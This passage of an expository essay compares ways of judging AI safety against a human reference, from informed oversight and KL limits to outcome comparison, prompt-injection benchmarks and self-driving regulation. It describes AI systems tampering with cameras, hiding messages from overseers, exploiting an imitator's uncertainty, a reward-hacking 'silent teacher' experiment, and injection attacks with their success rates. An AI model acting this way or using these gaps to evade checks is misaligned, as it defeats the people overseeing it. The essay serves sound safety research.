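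Christiano proposed having the AI produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report might list the books it borrows from. Training would reward an informative report even when it exposed plagiarism and so lowered the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues object that nobody knows what a report should contain in general. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and an overseer who asks about both might miss another offense she hasn't thought of.

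The overseer can't reject everything she doesn't understand, because every action has many consequences that nobody foresees. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. Rejecting such designs would rule out many of the useful things that an AI could do. He thinks the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but doesn't need to fully understand how it works. For example, fitting a line to data by computer is much easier than working out a good line by hand, but the fitted line probably doesn't contain any knowledge that the statistician lacks.

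*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a later version of the problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program looks for actions that lead to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may in some sense "know" about the tampering, and the question is how to get that knowledge out of it.

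An efficient observer might be unable to recognise some harms. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers this possibility, using Fermat's test for prime numbers as its main example. To test n, pick a smaller number a at random and check whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Almost all other numbers fail, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a. Someone who found the test first and defined "prime" as "whatever passes" would have no way of noticing that 561 passes for a different reason than primes do.

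The Rabin–Miller test is better than Fermat's. It uses the fact that, for a prime, only 1 and −1 leave the remainder 1 when squared. 2²⁸⁰ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 561, but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. But people had Fermat's test for many years before they had a test like this, and Fermat's test doesn't show how to build a better one. An AI might similarly have learned to predict good-looking pictures without anyone having an efficient way to tell the two causes apart. Reading its internal states would not help then, because we would have no efficient procedure to apply to them.

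ARC knows of no function with two clearly different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, it sees only about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. ARC is cautious because the claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, which would be very surprising, and because the failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence while nobody has precisely defined "different mechanisms". If the claim is false, developers could still try to make cameras so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier. ARC finds this worrying because safety would then depend on the defenders staying stronger than the AIs.

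A narrower fix requires the overseer to know only the probabilities with which the AI chooses, not to understand its thoughts. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes an extra reward for randomness. In the generator example, an agent that picks a truly random 256-bit string would earn 256 bits' worth of reward, while one that always uses the generator would earn at most 128. The proposal leaves open whether this works as a general solution. An agent whose task is to write a sound plan has no obvious reason to be as random as possible.

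### Training by likelihood

Taylor's alternative to a discriminator is a method she calls retrodiction. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual answer. She lists this method as having no problem with hidden messages.

Suppose a person writes down 256 random bits. An imitator that gives every string the same probability gets a log score of log₂ 2⁻²⁵⁶ = −256. An imitator that uses only a pseudorandom generator gives almost every string a probability of zero, so it almost certainly scores minus infinity. One that uses the generator half of the time and true randomness the other half scores about −257. The first imitator scores highest, although no efficient discriminator could tell it from either of the others.

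This depends on the AI drawing its answers from the distribution it stated. It also gives much weaker protection against rare misbehavior. An imitator that reserves one millionth of its probability for messages of its own choosing loses only about a millionth of a point on each answer. In an example of this size, Yudkowsky concludes that it would take about seven million human samples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor. Each sample is a day of a person's thinking, so that is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano replied that a cleverer method could probably manage with a fixed number of samples for each dishonest predictor, but he had not worked one out.

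Taylor also points out that an imitator may be able to produce an answer easily without being able to calculate its probability. Suppose a person picks two large primes and writes down their product, followed by the primes themselves. A program can imitate this easily by picking the primes first. But a language model that writes one token at a time, without thinking beforehand, has to write the product and then factor it, which is infeasible for large enough numbers. A discriminator would notice wrong factors by multiplying them. Letting the model reason privately before it answers solves this, but the probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are too many to add up. Taylor and colleagues found a similar limit in variational autoencoders, a type of model they thought promising in 2016. These models can imitate people efficiently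 only by using "reversible" algorithms, and the researchers didn't know which human tasks such algorithms can do.

The score also doesn't show how good the imitator is in absolute terms. Suppose it averages −300 on the accountant's emails. The best possible score might be −290, if most of the loss comes from her unpredictable choice of words, or −100, if the imitator is missing something important. Nobody can tell which without knowing how unpredictable she is. In Taylor's Sudoku example, by contrast, a discriminator can detect that the puzzle is wrong.

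Cao and Vempala's theorem offers a partial remedy. If the imitator gets every Sudoku wrong, a checker has an advantage of about 1 over the 81 squares. By their formula, a slightly larger model could then lower the average prediction error by at least 1/(4 × 81), or about 0.003 per square. A developer who trained the larger model and saw the error fall by that much would know the imitator was flawed, even without knowing the best possible score. If training failed to find the improvement, she would see no change and might think the imitator was good.

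## Stricter standards: bounding ratios and comparing outcomes

An additive tolerance gives every event the same allowance, however rare, so an imitator can satisfy it and still cause explosions 100,000 times as often as a careful operator. A chemical plant could prevent this by limiting the ratio between an event's probability under the imitator and its probability under the operator. Alternatively, it could compare only what happens to the plant under each of them, rather than how they behave.

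### A limit on the ratio

Let A be the AI and H the human reference. A ratio limit requires that, for every event E,

Pr[E happens with A] ≤ 2ᵏ × Pr[E happens with H]

The plant's managers choose k. With k = 10 the factor is 1,024, which can raise a one-in-a-billion chance of an explosion only to about one in a million. Anything the operator would never do stays impossible.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, explain why it matters to bound the ratio of probabilities for rare events. They would worry much less about an event whose probability rises from 1 to 2 percent than about one that rises from one in a billion to 1 percent, because people keep truly devastating events very unlikely. Both rises are about one percentage point, so both fit within the same additive tolerance. If a person never does something, they add, "there might be an arbitrarily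 good reason for that".

A ratio limit also rules out an imitator that omits precautions, such as one that never presses the emergency stop. An additive tolerance can allow this because emergencies are rare. If the human operator always presses the stop when the pressure passes the red line, the probability that she fails to do so is zero, and a ratio limit requires the same of the imitator. This works only because she is so reliable. If she missed one emergency in a hundred, k = 10 would allow the imitator to miss all of them.

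A simple system that respects the limit asks the operator for 1,024 independent proposals and has an AI pick the one it rates highest. The AI can't pick a catastrophic proposal unless she made one, so the probability that it picks one is at most 1,024 times the probability that a single proposal is catastrophic. This holds even if nobody can recognize the catastrophe, so the limit covers hidden messages and harmful side effects that no efficient observer could find. The result is usually about as good as the best thousandth of her work, which is an improvement, but an AI can't go far beyond her this way.

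*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, discusses a closely related method called quantilization. The system picks at random among the good-enough actions from a trusted distribution. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find a bad one. The paper also lists three drawbacks. Selecting more strongly seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A system that uses quantilization has no special reason to keep using it when it improves itself or builds a successor. Somebody also has to supply the trusted distribution.

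The last point matters because nobody will ask an operator for 1,024 plans before every decision. An imitator would have to write them, and selection amplifies its errors along with its good ideas. If the imitator matches the operator only to an additive tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the upper bound on the probability of an explosion becomes 1,024 × (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴), or about 10 percent.

The limit also has to apply to the whole run, not to each decision. Suppose a fraud takes three unusual decisions in a row, and the accountant makes each of them one time in a thousand, so she commits the fraud one time in a billion. An AI that rates the fraudulent option highest then picks from 1,024 of her proposals at each step. The option appears among them 64 percent of the time, so the AI completes the fraud with probability 0.64³, or about 26 percent. If it picked from 1,024 complete runs instead, the probability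 would be about one in a million.

Testing can't show that a ratio limit holds for every event. For explosions alone, testers would need millions of shifts without one from the imitator, and about three billion from the operator to show that her own rate is as low as one in a billion. Other things can go wrong too, so the plant would have to rely on how it built the system.

### A limit on the average

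During training, an average is easier to limit than a maximum. The usual choice is the KL divergence from the AI to the reference, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the AI's behavior. A program can add it up one token at a time. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

An average can hide one enormous ratio among many small ones. Suppose the AI causes the one-in-a-billion explosion in 10 percent of its runs and otherwise behaves exactly as the operator does. Its KL divergence from her is

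0.1 × ln(0.1 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / (1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 1.842 − 0.095 ≈ 1.75 nats

The explosion has become 100 million times as likely, but the logarithm turns that factor into 18.4, and the average counts it for only a tenth of the runs. The same sum gives the highest probability that each budget allows:

| KL budget for the whole run | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster |
|---|---|
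| 0.15 nats | 1% |
| 1.75 nats | 10% |
| 10 nats | 52% |
| 20 nats | 97% |

A ratio limit with k = 10 keeps the KL divergence below 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats. The reverse doesn't hold, because a KL limit of 6.9 nats allows the disaster a probability of about 37 percent, while the ratio limit allows at most one in a million.

A finite KL limit still has an advantage over an additive tolerance, because it rules out anything the reference never does. Any chance that the AI does such a thing makes the divergence infinite.

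### Reinforcement learning close to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the reference in a KL limit is an imitator of a person instead of the person. Chatbot developers commonly use a limit of this kind: while reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to increase a reward, a KL penalty keeps it close to its base model, the imitator of human text that it started from. The reward never quite matches what the developers want, and the penalty is supposed to stop the chatbot from exploiting the difference.

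An additive tolerance would do this job badly. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a reward-maximizing agent must stay within a given total variation distance of its reference, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely. This is true even if the reference is the trusted person herself. If forging a record earns the most reward, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 will raise the probability of forgery by the full 0.01.

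A different weakness of a KL limit is that an AI can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a human, while the AI is far from the human. Suppose the accountant never forges a record and her imitator forges one in a thousand. The KL divergence from her to the imitator, which prediction training reduces, is 0.001 nats. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the KL divergence from the AI to the accountant is infinite.

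Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computer program that could describe the person, giving shorter programs more weight and dropping those that the records contradict. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the accountant's records so far.
2. Pick a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the first invoice dated 2030. Write a second program that agrees with the first until that event and afterward does whatever earns the most reward.
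3. Records from before the event can't tell the two programs apart. If the second is Δ bits longer, it therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight, however many records there are.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking program that share of its belief. An agent that follows this program from then on pays about Δ bits of KL divergence once, and nothing more for the rest of its life.

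The imitator reasonably assigns some probability to many actions, because its data don't show what the accountant would do in 2030, and the agent exploits this uncertainty. More data hardly helps, because it affects how far the agent must diverge from the imitator only by changing how complicated an event has to be before it counts as new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

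How worrying this is depends on the size of the budget. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, too few to encode any realistic program that searches for high rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget this small fails. But developers usually set a penalty for each token. A model that drifts by 0.01 nats per token drifts by 10,000 nats over a million tokens, which is enough to encode a program of about 1.8 kilobytes. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total drift rather than the drift per token.

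### The silent teacher

They also tried this on Mixtral, a language model much weaker than today's. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small program scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. The reference was also Mixtral, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

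With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and after a few silent exchanges Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget on the same strategy and succeeded only some of the time.

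Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7 percent of pairs, and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7 percent. It also judged the original more complex and less predictable in 71 and 96 percent of pairs.

An agent that always does something its reference model does with probability p has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) from that model. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do anything that Mixtral does at least once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) runs. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral's errors as an imitator let the agent playing the teacher stay within 10 nats of Mixtral while being more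 than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can easily steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, but not that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple in general, which the theorem about 2030 requires. Silence was probably the highest-reward policy in this game, but it was simple because it is repetitive. The behavior was also rude rather than dangerous.

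### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference so that it underestimates what the person might do. Suppose three models of the accountant all remain plausible for one kind of invoice:

| | Approve | Query | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Model 3 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Lowest value | 85% | 8% | 0% |

The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability in its column. These add up to 93 percent, and in the remaining 7 percent of cases it asks the accountant. If one of the three models is the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise the KL divergence, so any agent that stays within a KL budget of the cautious imitator also stays within that budget of her. The agent can't exploit the imitator's ignorance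 about 2030, because the imitator withholds probability where the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator comes from the earlier work on rare events. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event is unlikely enough when the person acts throughout, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts in her place. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. Both results assume that the models the imitator considers include a correct one of the person, and that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it.

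"Unlikely enough" is a severe condition. Their toy example imitates a travel agent who recommends restaurants, using about half a million candidate models of her. If all the models start with equal weight, their formula gives a limit below 100 percent only for events whose probability with the travel agent has more than 20 quadrillion zeros after the decimal point, so in effect the theorem covers only things she would never do. The imitator did much better in simulation than the theorem guarantees. It asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 time steps, and over 20 runs no client became dissatisfied enough to leave.

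The method also takes too much computation to run, because it has to weigh every candidate model. Nobody has trained a large language model this way. Training several models and comparing them might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit how far an AI surpasses people, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

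### Predicted and real outcomes

A ratio limit keeps all of the AI's behavior close to the person's, including harmless features such as speed and wording. A firm that cares about results could compare those directly. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of this for programs that make predictions, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis.

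Such a prediction is hard to check because each patient either survives or doesn't, and the five years can't be repeated. Dwork and colleagues therefore use the predictor to simulate outcomes. If it gives patient i a survival probability of pᵢ, the simulated patient survives with probability pᵢ. The predictor is acceptable if no distinguisher in a chosen class can tell real pairs of patient and outcome from simulated pairs with an advantage above ε. The formula is the same as for an imitator, with real outcomes in place of the human reference.

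A predictor can pass without knowing what will happen. Suppose it is already determined which half of the patients will survive, but no efficient observer can tell which half. A predictor that gives every patient a 50 percent chance then passes, because its coin tosses look like the real results to any such observer.

How demanding the definition is depends on what the distinguisher may inspect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the predictor with one of four kinds of access:

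- **No access:** the board gets patient files with outcomes, real or made up.
- **Sample access:** it also gets the prediction for each of these patients.
- **Oracle access:** it can ask for predictions about any patient, including invented ones.
- **Code access:** it can read the program.

Seeing the predictions can make it much easier for the board to tell real files from made-up ones. Suppose every patient has a 50 percent chance of survival, but the predictor assigns 60 percent to half of them and 40 percent to the others, by a rule too complicated for the board to work out. Without the predictions, the board sees 50 percent survival in both the real and the made-up files. With them, it can check how often the predictor's more likely outcome occurs. It occurs in 60 percent of the made-up files and 50 percent of the real ones, so the advantage is 0.10.

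At the two lower levels, a good predictor exists whatever the real world is like, and its size grows only in proportion to the distinguishers' size and to 1/ε². At the two upper levels, under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, no general method can keep the predictor's size polynomial in the distinguishers' size and 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues take this gap as a reason to give auditors of risk scores, such as those that courts use, the right to query the program and not just see a list of its past predictions.

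They built the definition for predictors, and an agent differs from a predictor in what it does to the outcome. A forecast of survival leaves the patient's chances alone in their model, so both kinds of file describe the same patients. When an AI approves an invoice, it changes what happens next. To carry the idea over, the firm would need:

- a record of what came of each invoice, such as whether the firm lost money;
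- a fair comparison, since the AI and the accountant can't both handle the same invoice, which means assigning invoices to them at random;
- a time by which the outcome must be known, because some frauds surface years later;
- a one-sided test, so that the AI doesn't fail for preventing more fraud than she does.

The distinguisher would then see each invoice and its outcome but not who handled it or how. An AI that works a thousand times as fast as the accountant would pass if its results were as good as hers. If she lets through one fraud in a thousand invoices and the AI lets through two, the firm would need about 20,000 invoices from each of them to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Random assignment also misses slow effects, such as suppliers learning what the AI overlooks and sending more of it to the whole firm.

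### Naming the bad outcome for software agents

Recent work on software agents, which read emails and web pages and act for a user, avoids several of these difficulties by choosing the harm in advance. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email and the AI model that reads the email obeys it.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines a yes-or-no test called Bad, which is 1 if the agent's output breaks the application's policy. An agent is secure if no efficient attacker can change the probability of Bad by more than ε by replacing harmless content with hostile content, as long as both contain the same permitted information. The paper also puts this in cryptography's real-and-ideal form, comparing the real agent with an ideal one that gets the user's instructions and the permitted information but never the attacker's commands. The comparison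 counts only policy violations, so if the ideal agent never commits any, the gap between the two agents is the real agent's violation rate.

In their experiments, Bad means that the output contains a particular marker, such as a secret code from another customer's records or the name of a forbidden action. They attacked two small models 48 times under each of six conditions. With no defense, 37.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. Putting the untrusted text between markers and telling the model to treat it as data raised the rate slightly, to 43.8 percent. A combination of defenses that removed the secrets and forbidden actions before the model read the text brought the rate to zero, though zero in 48 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The test looks for exact strings, so it would miss paraphrased secrets and other kinds of damage, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge.

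*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces the list of forbidden outputs with a reference agent. In the agents it covers, a trusted program fixes the agent's plan before reading any untrusted content. The reference agent has the same plan and safeguards as the real one, but its language model never obeys instructions hidden in that content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing about the user's data from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

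Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker's email contains the hidden instruction "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, this doesn't count as a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the hidden instruction also asks for a password-reset code and the assistant includes it, that is a leak even without a specific rule about reset codes, since no email would make the reference agent send the code. Dongol worked through 25 such examples with a computer proof assistant. For instance, he proved that when each injected instruction can trigger only one tool call, an agent is secure if, before reading the first untrusted message, it loses every tool that an injection could use.

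The definition permits any fault the reference agent has, as with a human reference. If Alice's plan sends her medical appointments along with her free hours, the reference sends them too, so an agent that does this still counts as secure. A safeguard that blocks every action also makes an agent perfectly secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job. The definition covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files without revealing anything. It also doesn't apply to agents that choose all their actions as they go, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference.

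### A careful and competent driver

Regulators of self-driving cars have used a human driver as the reference for several years, but they compare safety rather than behavior. UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane, has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). Its central rule, as given in the legal database Lexploria, is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

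Whether an accident counts as preventable depends on the driver used as a reference. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes how the regulation uses two mathematical driver models, for three kinds of motorway event, to separate the accidents that the system must avoid from the rest. As an illustration, suppose a model driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. At 25 meters per second (90 kilometers an hour), she travels 25 meters before braking and 45 meters while braking, so she can avoid hitting something that appears 80 meters ahead but not something 60 meters ahead.

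Human performance is only a minimum here. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds could stop within 50 meters, with no penalty for being faster than the human. The regulation even requires it to use the extra ability, because it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a similar standard for driverless cars generally. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles under which such cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these rules also require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's.

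The government then had to define this driver. Its consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. The department decided against the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It says any data from human drivers should come from sober, attentive people who follow the rules. This standard is stricter than matching the drivers actually on the road, but it is partly an ideal, so nobody can simply measure how often such a driver crashes.

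The department also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Testing whether cars met the target would require far more driving than British trials can supply, and the result would arrive only after the cars were on the road. If careful drivers cause one death in 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse. The largest record the paper cites is Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, with 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

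The department therefore proposes ten principles of behavior for approving a car, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. It assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. Although the law specifies an outcome, the test before deployment again compares behavior, and yearly monitoring has to show whether the fleet achieves that outcome. A British proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a set of behaviors, as long as they explain how they apply the standard.

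### Who writes the list

Driving regulators can name the outcomes to compare because the main harms are few and visible. The police usually record collisions, and hardly anyone disputes that they are bad. Accounting has no comparable list of harms. A firm would think of fraud, double payments and late payments, but it might not think of an AI emailing the supplier list to a stranger. An AI that did this would pass if the firm compared only the outcomes it had thought of.

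The human reference was meant to make the list unnecessary. The accountant doesn't send the supplier list to strangers, so an observer who reads the outgoing email can catch an AI that does, even if nobody thought of that danger beforehand. When the firm stops asking whether the AI behaves as she does, it loses this protection, but it no longer has to reject an AI for being faster or more accurate than she is.

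A definition of safe AI could try to combine the two standards by comparing outcomes for harms that can be named and applying a ratio limit to everything else. But a ratio limit restricts useful and harmful novelty alike. If the AI finds a way of detecting fraud that the accountant it is compared with would never have used, the limit forbids it unless somebody first decides the difference is harmless and exempts it.
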